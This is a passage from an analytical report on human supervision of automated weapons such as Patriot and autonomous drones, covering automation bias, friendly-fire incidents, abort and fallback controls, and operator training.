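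Long use of a machine can make a person's judgement less independent of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases. The task did not involve weapons, but the result suggests a risk for crews who learn to identify targets mainly from the software's labels. When asked for an independent opinion, these crews may repeat the software's classification from memory.

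### Explanations and confidence displays

Developers often propose helping reviewers by adding explanations to the machine's advice. In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the system's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed the gap between strikes based on human intelligence and strikes based on the AI system.

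These results measure people's willingness to approve a strike, not whether they approve the right ones. If an explanation made reviewers accept every proposal more readily, they would veto fewer valid engagements but also catch fewer wrong ones. Suppose 2% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the explanation halves both the reviewer's catch rate, from 60% to 30%, and their false vetoes, from 5% to 2.5%. The force then recovers about 25 valid engagements and lets six more wrong ones through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a measure of trust doesn't show.

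Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs get people to question a machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A label such as "matches known tank features" mostly restates the classification. An operator who also sees the original camera image has a chance to notice that the vehicle is a combine harvester.

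A display of the machine's confidence could be more useful if the confidence is high when the machine is right and low when it is wrong. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time, one of which was better at assessing its own performance. Participants trusted that one about 34% more, and they less often helped it needlessly or left it alone when it needed help. But each of the two rounds had only eight participants, and the task didn't involve deciding whether to fire a weapon.

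People are also swayed by assurances about an adviser that have no bearing on the case in front of them. The aircraft surveys described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested. This would ordinarily be sensible, because a good test record is evidence of good average performance. But a weapon's record applies only to the tested envelope, and outside it the operator may give the machine credit for results it achieved under different conditions.

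### People misidentify targets too

The first argument for relying on machines is that people make mistakes without them. At the start of March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, first attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, and many people took this to mean ground-launched missiles.

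The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the American jets. The *Journal* cited sources familiar with initial reports on the incident. One source said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the jets, because an Iranian drone had just got through their air defences and killed six American soldiers. While the investigation continued, Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved.

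The US military does not appear to have published the investigation's findings. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), a later report on one of the pilots, still describes the event as Kuwaiti friendly fire. If the *Journal*'s account is right, a person in a cockpit decided three times to fire. The three mistakes were unlikely to be independent, because someone who has wrongly concluded that a formation is hostile will probably treat every aircraft in it as hostile, much as faulty software repeats the same error on every similar target.

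A second case is too recent to support either side. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the military blamed incorrect targeting by another US aircraft. That description does not establish whether a person, software or both made the mistake.

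The Kuwait shootdown shows that human control doesn't prevent misidentification, but one event can't establish whether people or machines make such mistakes more often. Investigators would need to know how many aircraft each had to identify, and under what conditions, to compare their error rates. Piloted fighters also rely on automated sensors and displays, so a pilot's mistake may begin with misleading information from a machine.

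The better choice can also change with the conditions. Suppose a person deciding without the machine's advice would be wrong in 5% of engagements. Inside the envelope, a machine that is wrong 2% of the time does better than that person, and the reviewer who catches 60% of its mistakes lowers the error rate among the engagements that go ahead to about 0.9%. Outside the envelope, 9.5% of the engagements the same reviewer lets through are wrong, nearly twice the rate of the person working alone. The person may also be wrong more than 5% of the time in those conditions, but if they aren't, the crew would make fewer wrong engagements by ignoring the machine's proposals than by checking each one.

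## Stopping the weapon and falling back safely

Operators who notice a failure in time and judge it correctly still need a control that works. They may have several, from limits set before launch to a command that aborts a missile in flight. The longer they wait, the less time they have and the more pieces of equipment must respond.

### The controls in order of use

| Control | Signal it needs | Speed | How it can fail |
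|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | None after launch | Immediate, once the weapon detects the limit | The settings are wrong, or the weapon misjudges its position |
| Refusing or withdrawing approval | None to refuse, a message to withdraw | Seconds | The withdrawal arrives after the launch |
| Changing operating mode | A command to the weapon's computer | Seconds | The crew is mistaken about the current mode |
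| Ordering a hold | A message to every crew that might fire | Seconds to minutes | One crew doesn't receive it |
| Aborting in flight | A radio link to the missile | Seconds | The flight is too short, or jamming blocks the link |

Limits set before launch still work when an enemy jams the radio. A time limit also restricts the area a weapon can reach. A drone flying at 100 km/h can reach anything within 50 kilometres in 30 minutes, but only within about 17 kilometres in 10 minutes, which is a ninth of the area. A limit on the number of shots is also useful. Scharre warns that, in the extreme case, a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

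Withdrawing approval is harder than refusing it. Suppose a message takes 20 seconds to get from headquarters to a battery, which fires 15 seconds after receiving approval. Since a withdrawal takes as long to arrive as the approval did, headquarters has only 15 seconds after approving the shot to change its mind. A crew that changes the operating mode instead needs to know whether this also cancels engagements already under way.

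A hold order tells crews to stop firing. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before an operator can correct it. If a faulty battery launches a missile every five seconds and a hold takes 30 seconds to work, the battery will launch about six more missiles before it stops. The order may also come too late to prevent the first mistake, as it would have on the cruiser USS Gettysburg in December 2024. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that by the time commanders saw the danger to a Navy jet, the code word for possible friendly fire could no longer save the aircraft.

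Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but nobody can stop ordinary shells once a gun has fired them. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second reaches a target 20 kilometres away in 20 seconds. If the display takes two seconds to show the launch and the abort takes two seconds to work, the operator has 16 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act. For a target 10 kilometres away, the operator has six seconds.

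Two controls that depend on the same equipment can fail together, as can two reviewers who watch the same display. If a hold and an abort both use a radio link that is down 8% of the time, they will fail together at least 8% of the time.

### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 5,500 metres. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors.

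Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The display showed it coming straight at the battery. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

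The aircraft's identification friend or foe device also failed to answer the battery's query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery didn't have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a factor, although a device without power could not have answered that query either.

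The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This limited what the crew knew about the surrounding air traffic. The board thought that more complete information would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. It had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited without signalling anyone, but waiting would have seemed very dangerous because it believed a missile was heading for it.

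Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. The RAF board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board had witness statements and shared information with the American investigators, but the two figures may count from different moments. A crew with a minute can watch how a track develops, but 10 seconds leaves time for little more than accepting or rejecting the software's label.

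US Central Command found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but concluded that the rules did not adequately protect friendly aircraft.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The effect of making a launcher ready depended on the operating mode:

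| Battery's mode | Launcher on standby | Launcher ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires at a target the software has classified as hostile, unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier, passing near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which also identified the track as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected the track and concluded that a missile was heading for its position. According to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made all three groups of operators increasingly confident.

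The tactical director at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to engage, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The order triggered an automatic engagement that killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

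Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the accident, gives more detail about the launch in *Blue On Blue*. His sources told him that the crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but two interceptors were leaving the launchers before anyone could check it.

Accounts of the order differ slightly. The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the command post ordered the battery to "launch status", in violation of proper procedures. The summary's account fits Hawley's version better.

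If Hawley is right, this was a case of mode confusion, in which a person gives a command suited to one mode while the machine is in another. In automatic mode, the order removed the last barrier to a launch, whereas in semi-automatic mode the crew would still have had to decide whether to fire.

The standby arrangement gave crews one of the "decision leverage points" that Hawley found scarce in automatic mode, but it controlled a whole launcher, so a crew could not hold fire on one doubtful track while making the launcher ready to fire at other missiles. A better design might have had separate commands for preparing the launcher and firing a missile, or a warning that the launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

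Crews held fire in two similar cases. About 100 miles farther south, Alpha Battery's display changed the second F/A-18 from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, which they had more time to do because they were farther away. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its commanders held back because they did not trust the system. The sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft.

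### The dispute over the missed abort

An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's judgement an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Central Command's spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

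Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire supports the board, because it suggests that a crew could detect the error from the flight data. But White's father said the interceptors destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds after his son reported seeing them launch. The warship's operator in the earlier example took 17 seconds to notice, understand, decide and press the control. The director also had to realise that an order meant to prepare the launchers had fired them.

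It is also uncertain what the data would have shown. Central Command and Riggs describe a jet that operators mistook for a missile or displays showed as one, so its speed might have revealed the error. In Hawley's 2017 account, the interceptor instead flew towards a false track created by radar interference, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. That track could have had a plausible speed for a missile, and checking it might then have made the director more confident. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct the events accurately.

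Aborting would also have seemed risky to anyone who believed the missile was real. Suppose the director thought a real missile would kill 20 people unless intercepted, while a mistaken engagement would kill one pilot. Aborting would then save lives on average only if the chance that the missile was real was below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

The director might have had reason to believe the chance was that low. According to Riggs, Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine real missiles. If there were 200 false tracks, only about 4% were real. However, several batteries appeared to confirm this track, and Riggs's sources say it did not resemble the earlier false ones.

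The board may therefore be right that an abort was possible, but the evidence does not show that a well-trained director would reliably have ordered one in time. The order to make the launchers ready is easier to criticise, since the director could have checked the operating mode first. But a system relies too heavily on one person's memory if forgetting the mode can launch a missile.

### Commands between two layers of software

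Commands can also go wrong when one program passes them to another. A drone boat may have onboard software that runs its engine and steering, and separate autonomy software that tells it where to go. In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents with such boats during tests in California.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" for starting the engine. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

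In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat struck the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck. Video of the collision shows the stalled boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The source was anonymous, and the Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment, so it is unclear exactly which commands failed.

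For example, a crew might turn off the engine at the boat's own panel before towing while the autonomy software still has a route to complete. If the onboard software accepts the autonomy software's next throttle command, the engine restarts. A stop command can also fail when the autonomy software reports it as sent but the onboard software has rejected it or never received it.

Weapon operators face the same problem, because a message that a hold has been sent doesn't prove that the launcher has stopped. The confirmation has to come from the launcher itself. A switch that physically cuts power to the firing circuit bypasses the software, but someone usually has to be close enough to use it.

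Designers can also make a machine stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. If a boat moving at 15 metres per second cuts its engine after three seconds without a signal, it travels 45 metres before the engine cuts and then coasts farther. Stopping automatically helps when the link fails, but the July collision shows that a stationary boat can still be in danger if other boats don't avoid it.

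### Why no fallback suits every weapon

A fallback state is what a weapon does when it can no longer continue as intended. An attack drone can usually abort, although its target may then escape. After aborting, it still needs somewhere to go, such as back to its operators or to empty ground, and an unexploded warhead endangers anyone who finds it.

A defensive gun or missile battery that stops firing exposes the people it protects. During a saturation attack, waiting for human approval of each engagement can be more dangerous than firing without it, although Scharre describes the need for approval as a natural fail-safe. The American rule that a weapon must stop or seek further input if it cannot stay within its limits is therefore much easier to apply to an attack drone than to a ship's last line of defence.

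In response to the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that authorisation, so the decision in effect put Patriot out of action. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down in that war.

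The same restriction could have been disastrous in the recent war with Iran. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that one US Army air-defence command had shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months, an average of nearly three a day. But attacks come in bursts, so losing defences for even a few minutes during a raid could be very harmful.

A partial fallback may be better than stopping completely. A crew could switch from automatic to semi-automatic mode, fire only at targets that a second radar confirms, or ask a neighbouring battery to cover the area before shutting down. Each option depends on something that may also have failed. The battery that shot down the Tornado, for instance, had no direct link to its headquarters, so it could not easily have arranged for another unit to take over.

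A drone that loses its radio link can also continue its attack. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes this as routine on both sides of the war in Ukraine. An operator selects a target, and software guides the drone through the final seconds even if jamming cuts the link. If the drone aborted whenever it lost the link, the enemy could defeat it by jamming.

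The risk of letting a drone continue depends on how long it flies on its own. In Ukrainian tests in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away. At 100 km/h, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for a civilian vehicle to get in the way.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives the findings of Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

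Investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would select the exact target. The most likely target was the station's propane tanks. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group transmitted radio signals. They found a small Nvidia computer on board, with unencrypted terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of objects the drone was trained to attack.

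This evidence comes from one side in the war, and some of it is not public. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas are strong evidence that such drones had no radio link to an operator. The conclusion that the software would select the final target depends more on the code that officials described.

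If the findings are correct, nobody could withdraw approval, order a hold or abort the attack after launch. The petrol station was 14 kilometres from the front line. Flying that distance alone would take more than eight minutes at an assumed speed of 100 km/h, about 28 times as long as the final 500 metres in the Ukrainian tests. People could have arrived at the station during the flight without the operators knowing.

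People therefore had to do all their checking before launch. They would have had to check the choice of petrol station, the route past nearby buildings, the terrain images, the types of object the software could attack, and what the drone should do if it missed. The drone crashed while trying to reach the station, so even perfect recognition of propane tanks might not have saved the people who died.

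The strike also differs from the Patriot accidents because the operators appear to have meant to attack a civilian site. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. A radio link might have let an operator steer the drone away from the apartment building, but it would not have protected the petrol station from an operator who intended to hit it.

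Operators who do want to prevent such harm need to give a drone without a link automatic fallbacks, such as disarming its warhead when it leaves a permitted area. If the drone navigates by matching terrain images, a mistaken match could also make it wrongly detect whether it has crossed the boundary. A timer that disarms the warhead after the expected flight time would not depend on the drone's position. It could disarm a drone that wandered for too long, but would not protect a building that the drone hit on the way to its target.

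## Training operators to take over

Automation takes away much of the practice that operators need for when it fails. Operators who engage every target by hand constantly identify tracks and weigh evidence. Those who supervise an automatic battery mostly watch, but have to do the same work at short notice when the software gets something wrong.

According to Hawley, Patriot's developers assumed that crews would need less training with automation. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, argue that automation often makes training more demanding. Operators still have to understand the air battle, but also how the software classifies tracks and what can cause it to misclassify them.

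Automated equipment is also poorly suited to teaching operators. Trainees on a manual system start with simple tasks and move on to harder ones, but an automated system does the simple tasks itself. Its display also filters out much of the raw data from which trainees could learn what different targets look like. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues considered it an open question whether operators should first learn on less automated equipment.

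In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that weapon crews, if they are similar, will become slow to recognise when they should hold fire long before they forget how to do it.

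### Drills and adaptive expertise

The Army board of inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain that the Army taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up the equipment. Repetition works well for setup, which follows a fixed sequence, but in an air battle the right action depends on what the crew can work out about each track.

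They distinguish two levels of skill. Routine expertise is reliable performance when things are what they appear to be. Adaptive expertise is the ability to recognise that a situation is out of the ordinary and work out what to do about it. Crews with only routine expertise often don't recognise that the situation has changed, so they fail at the first of the four steps of an intervention.

Adaptive expertise depends on experience of unusual cases. Under time pressure, experts usually recognise a pattern they have met before, recall what worked, and mentally rehearse it before acting, rather than listing and comparing options. This lets a good operator decide in seconds, but a crew that has only seen correct labels has learned that a hostile symbol means a hostile target.

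Operators still need drills, because an operator who has to search for the right switch has little attention left for questioning a track. But a crew that performs its drills perfectly may mistakenly think it is ready for combat, and so may its commanders if they test only the drills.

### Certification, skill and time at the console

Patriot crews qualify by passing a series of gunnery tables, groups of tasks that increase in difficulty. In one battalion that Hawley and Mares describe, soldiers had to master the basics (Table IV) within 90 days of arriving, fight a medium-intensity air battle as part of a crew (Table VIII) within 180, and fight a high-intensity one (Table XII) within 270. The "limited standard" that the board criticized was Table VIII. Soldiers often told the researchers that passing it was like getting a learner's permit.

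Hawley and colleagues compared American preparation times with those for two similar jobs:

| Job | Time from starting training to full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The American enlisted soldiers spent 19 weeks of their nine months on a course, but more than half of it covered maintenance, leaving fewer than ten weeks for air battles. Israeli officers worked their way up through junior positions before joining a crew that answered real alerts. They also had to keep passing practical examinations, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

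Hawley and colleagues relied on a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman, that reaching the lowest level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. At 40 hours a week, nine months is about 1,560 hours and 31 months is about 5,400, but those totals include a lot of time that isn't practice. The researchers did not compare how well the crews performed, so the longer Israeli apprenticeship doesn't prove that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. They say neither benchmark is necessarily the right answer.

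Longer training would also achieve little if soldiers then moved to another job. If a posting lasts three years, an operator who needs 31 months to qualify would serve only five months afterwards, and only about one operator in seven would be fully qualified at any time. Hawley and colleagues point to Army aviation as an alternative. Its warrant officers, who are technical specialists, keep flying throughout their careers, while commissioned officers eventually move on to staff work and command.

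In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) found junior people in important positions more than a decade after the shootdowns. Every officer they saw in charge of a battery's control station was a lieutenant, usually the most junior type of officer. In one crew, a private routinely served as the lieutenant's assistant, normally a sergeant's job.

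### What the Army tried after 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios that include surprises not covered in the briefing. Hawley and Mares agreed, but warned against simply adding the events of 2003 to the exercises. Crews would learn to recognise those particular events, but the next war would bring different surprises.

A series of tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify targets, but Hawley reports that the Army never included this information in operator training.

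As a unit prepared to test new software in 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team saw soldiers complete one training event after another without reaching the performance goals. During the test, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", as were conditions that can cause them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. Army evaluators concluded that the training standard did not prepare operators well enough to use the software.

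The Army also changed Patriot's controls by adding a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. This setting replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. According to Armed Forces Journal, the researchers were mildly surprised that such improvements required crews to learn new procedures and so increased the need for training.

The same team and the Air Defense School then built a trial course around deliberate practice, in which trainees work on specific weaknesses while an expert watches and corrects them. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took part. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results for both the training's effectiveness and the soldiers' response to it, but gives no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Units could later acquire more training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise the teaching, which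 the researchers considered the most important part.

By 2017, Hawley saw real improvements. The Army accepted that the system was sometimes wrong, instructors taught trainees to question its classifications, and training included incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved on from the console before they became truly proficient. Crews still had incidents like those of 2003 when tests departed from the script.

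### Evidence from later studies

The Army's most demanding rehearsals are now probably better than its routine training. Before a unit goes overseas, a specialist team puts its crews through three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Graves and colleagues watched two of these events. The people running the simulation added new problems during each battle, and some scenarios included damaged equipment or poor communications. Observers then reviewed the battle with the crew and adjusted the next one so the crew could practise whatever had gone badly.

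These events last up to two weeks. Even in ten full days, a crew would fight only 30 to 40 battles, or 10 to 30 hours in total. That is enough to expose weaknesses, but it is a small part of the practice Norman's rule requires.

Graves and colleagues also developed a computer-based course on making decisions in air battles. Soldiers who tried it rated their skills significantly higher afterwards in 6 of 11 areas. Self-ratings are weak evidence, because people can feel more capable without catching more mistakes. But it's encouraging that soldiers found the course useful and engaging even though it didn't reproduce Patriot's classified displays.

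In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9. Automation bias averaged 3.0, and most soldiers said the Army's emphasis on its dangers had made them unlikely to follow the machine blindly.

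That confidence may be partly justified, but the warrant officers, who tended to know the system best, worried more than the others about automation bias. Drzymala and colleagues also found that the two problems are connected, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the display has no reason to question it. Soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, often while deployed.

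Course length can depend on trainees' experience. In 2023 NTSA, an American training and simulation association, reported on Ukrainian soldiers learning to operate Patriot at Fort Sill in Oklahoma. The base's commander said their course differed from the usual one because they had more experience than most students. This fits Hawley's view that training should end when people reach a standard, not on a fixed date.

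None of these studies measured whether crews now catch more of Patriot's mistakes than they did in 2003. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments with sonar operators, West Point cadets and Israeli personnel compared participants trained to catch the machine's errors with participants who lacked that training.

### A training sequence

The research suggests a course that starts with knowledge of the machine and gradually takes away the trainees' certainty that it is right:

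1. **Learn the envelope and the known failures.** Trainees study how reliable the software is in different conditions, what causes its errors and what each error looks like on the display.
2. **Practise without the automation.** Trainees identify recorded tracks from speed, height, course and radio replies, with the software's labels hidden.
3. **Meet unannounced faults.** Instructors introduce errors in some sessions and not in others.
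4. **Take over under load.** The fault comes while the crew is dealing with real attacks, radio calls and other tracks.
5. **Fall back.** The crew restricts whatever it can no longer trust and keeps the rest of the defence working.
6. **Review.** Instructors explain why each decision was right or wrong, and the crew repeats the part that went badly.
7. **Repeat at intervals.** Crews return for new scenarios before their skills fade.

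In the second step, trainees can practise judging ballistic missile tracks by slowing down or pausing a recording, then work up to full speed.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner and colleagues, 2008) provides the best direct evidence for letting trainees experience faults. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system using software that diagnosed faults. Some saw the software give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group then checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting the software's advice, although they still didn't check everything. A warning in a manual is therefore not enough, and experiencing one or two failures in training doesn't fully prevent over-reliance.

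Instructors have to decide how often the machine should fail in training. If the software is wrong about 2% of tracks, as in the earlier examples, a trainee who judges 600 tracks will see only about 12 errors. Raising the rate to 20% provides about 120, but trainees may get used to it and veto too many valid engagements when they return to a more reliable machine. A sensible course could start with frequent faults, to teach trainees what they look like, and then lower the rate towards the real one.

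Pilots train for something very similar to the fifth step when they practise recovering from an aircraft upset, an unintended departure from normal flight such as a steep bank or a stall. For NASA's *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report*, Gawron (2002) tested 40 newly hired airline pilots with different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience. All 40 recovered from an upset caused by wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that airlines routinely train for. But few knew how to use a bank to recover when the nose was too high, and very few thought of using the engines to counter a roll when the normal controls had failed. The pilots' training carried over poorly to emergencies they had not practised.

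Operators need to practise regularly because air-battle skills are "highly perishable", according to the battalion programme that Hawley and Mares describe. They recommend going over the basics again if more than a month passes between a soldier's initial course and crew training. After a group has used a scenario about three times, trainees recognise it and start playing to win the exercise, so a course that repeats every few months needs new scenarios regularly.

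### One air-defence session

The following training session is invented, but its fault resembles the wrongly matched tracks in the test of Patriot's new software. A three-person crew defends an airfield with a battery in automatic mode. A lieutenant commands, an assistant watches the tracks, and a third soldier handles communications. Role players act as headquarters and a neighbouring battery, and the equipment records the display and every radio call.

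Fourteen minutes into the battle, the instructor shifts the radar picture from the neighbouring battery by three kilometres. A friendly jet returning to the airfield now appears twice, and only one of the two tracks carries its identification reply. The session then runs as follows:

| Seconds after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | The software labels the second track a hostile cruise missile and will fire at 50 seconds |
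| 18 | The assistant says that the track has the same speed, height and course as the jet |
| 29 | The lieutenant orders a hold on that track |
| 32 | The hold takes effect |
| 40 | The lieutenant switches the whole battery to semi-automatic mode |
| 75 | Two real ballistic missiles appear, and the crew has 15 seconds to engage both |
| 84 | The crew authorises fire at one of them |
| 93 | The crew authorises fire at the other, three seconds too late |
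| 110 | The lieutenant warns headquarters about the duplicate track |

If the instructor recorded only whether the crew had avoided friendly fire, it would pass. Drzymala and colleagues recommend also scoring the skills behind the result, using behaviour that an observer can see. The sheet for this session might look like this:

| Skill | Standard | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Question the track within 20 seconds of the label | 13 seconds | Yes |
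| Act in time | Hold takes effect before second 50 | Second 32 | Yes |
| Judge | Name evidence other than the software's label | Speed, height and course | Yes |
| Use the control | Confirm with the launcher that it is holding | Nobody checked | No |
| Fall back | Restrict only what the fault affects | Restricted everything | No |
| Keep defending | Engage both ballistic missiles in time | One of two | No |
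| Report | Warn headquarters within 2 minutes of the label | 105 seconds | Yes |

The crew saved the jet with 18 seconds to spare, but its reaction to the fault let a missile through. In the review, the instructor replays the recording and asks the lieutenant why the whole battery had to change mode. Only the neighbour's radar picture was wrong, and the battery's own radar was tracking the ballistic missiles. The lieutenant could have required approval for aircraft and cruise missiles and left ballistic missile defence in automatic mode. The crew then runs the last minute again while the details are fresh.

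The next session should not reward the crew for memorising this one. If the crew has concluded that two parallel tracks always mean one friendly aircraft, the instructor can run a scenario in which a cruise missile follows a friendly jet. Holding fire would then be a mistake, and the crew would have to find other evidence, such as a position report from the pilot.

### Surprises that nobody can rehearse

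The main objection to this kind of training is that the most dangerous faults are the ones nobody knows about, such as undiscovered software errors, and instructors cannot simulate them. Even when instructors can foresee a fault, they may not know how the weapon would behave. A simulator also contains its designers' assumptions. If a Patriot simulator in 1990 had kept perfect time, crews could have trained on it for weeks without seeing the clock drift that later disabled the battery at Dhahran.

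Simulators are especially poor at reproducing long, uneventful shifts. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time but rarely monitor the system for long periods at home, so they get little practice at staying vigilant. In a 30-minute training battle, everyone knows something is about to happen, so a quick response is a poor guide to how operators would respond at the end of a quiet night. Instructors could reduce this problem by occasionally simulating a fault during a long, uneventful shift, as long as the equipment could not fire real missiles.

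Supporters of varied practice reply that crews don't need to rehearse every fault, because some habits help with many faults. For example, checking a label against independent evidence would help with interference, a bad radar picture or a classification rule that is too broad. Hawley and Mares argue that adaptive expertise develops over time if scenarios become steadily less familiar and harder and trainees get immediate feedback.

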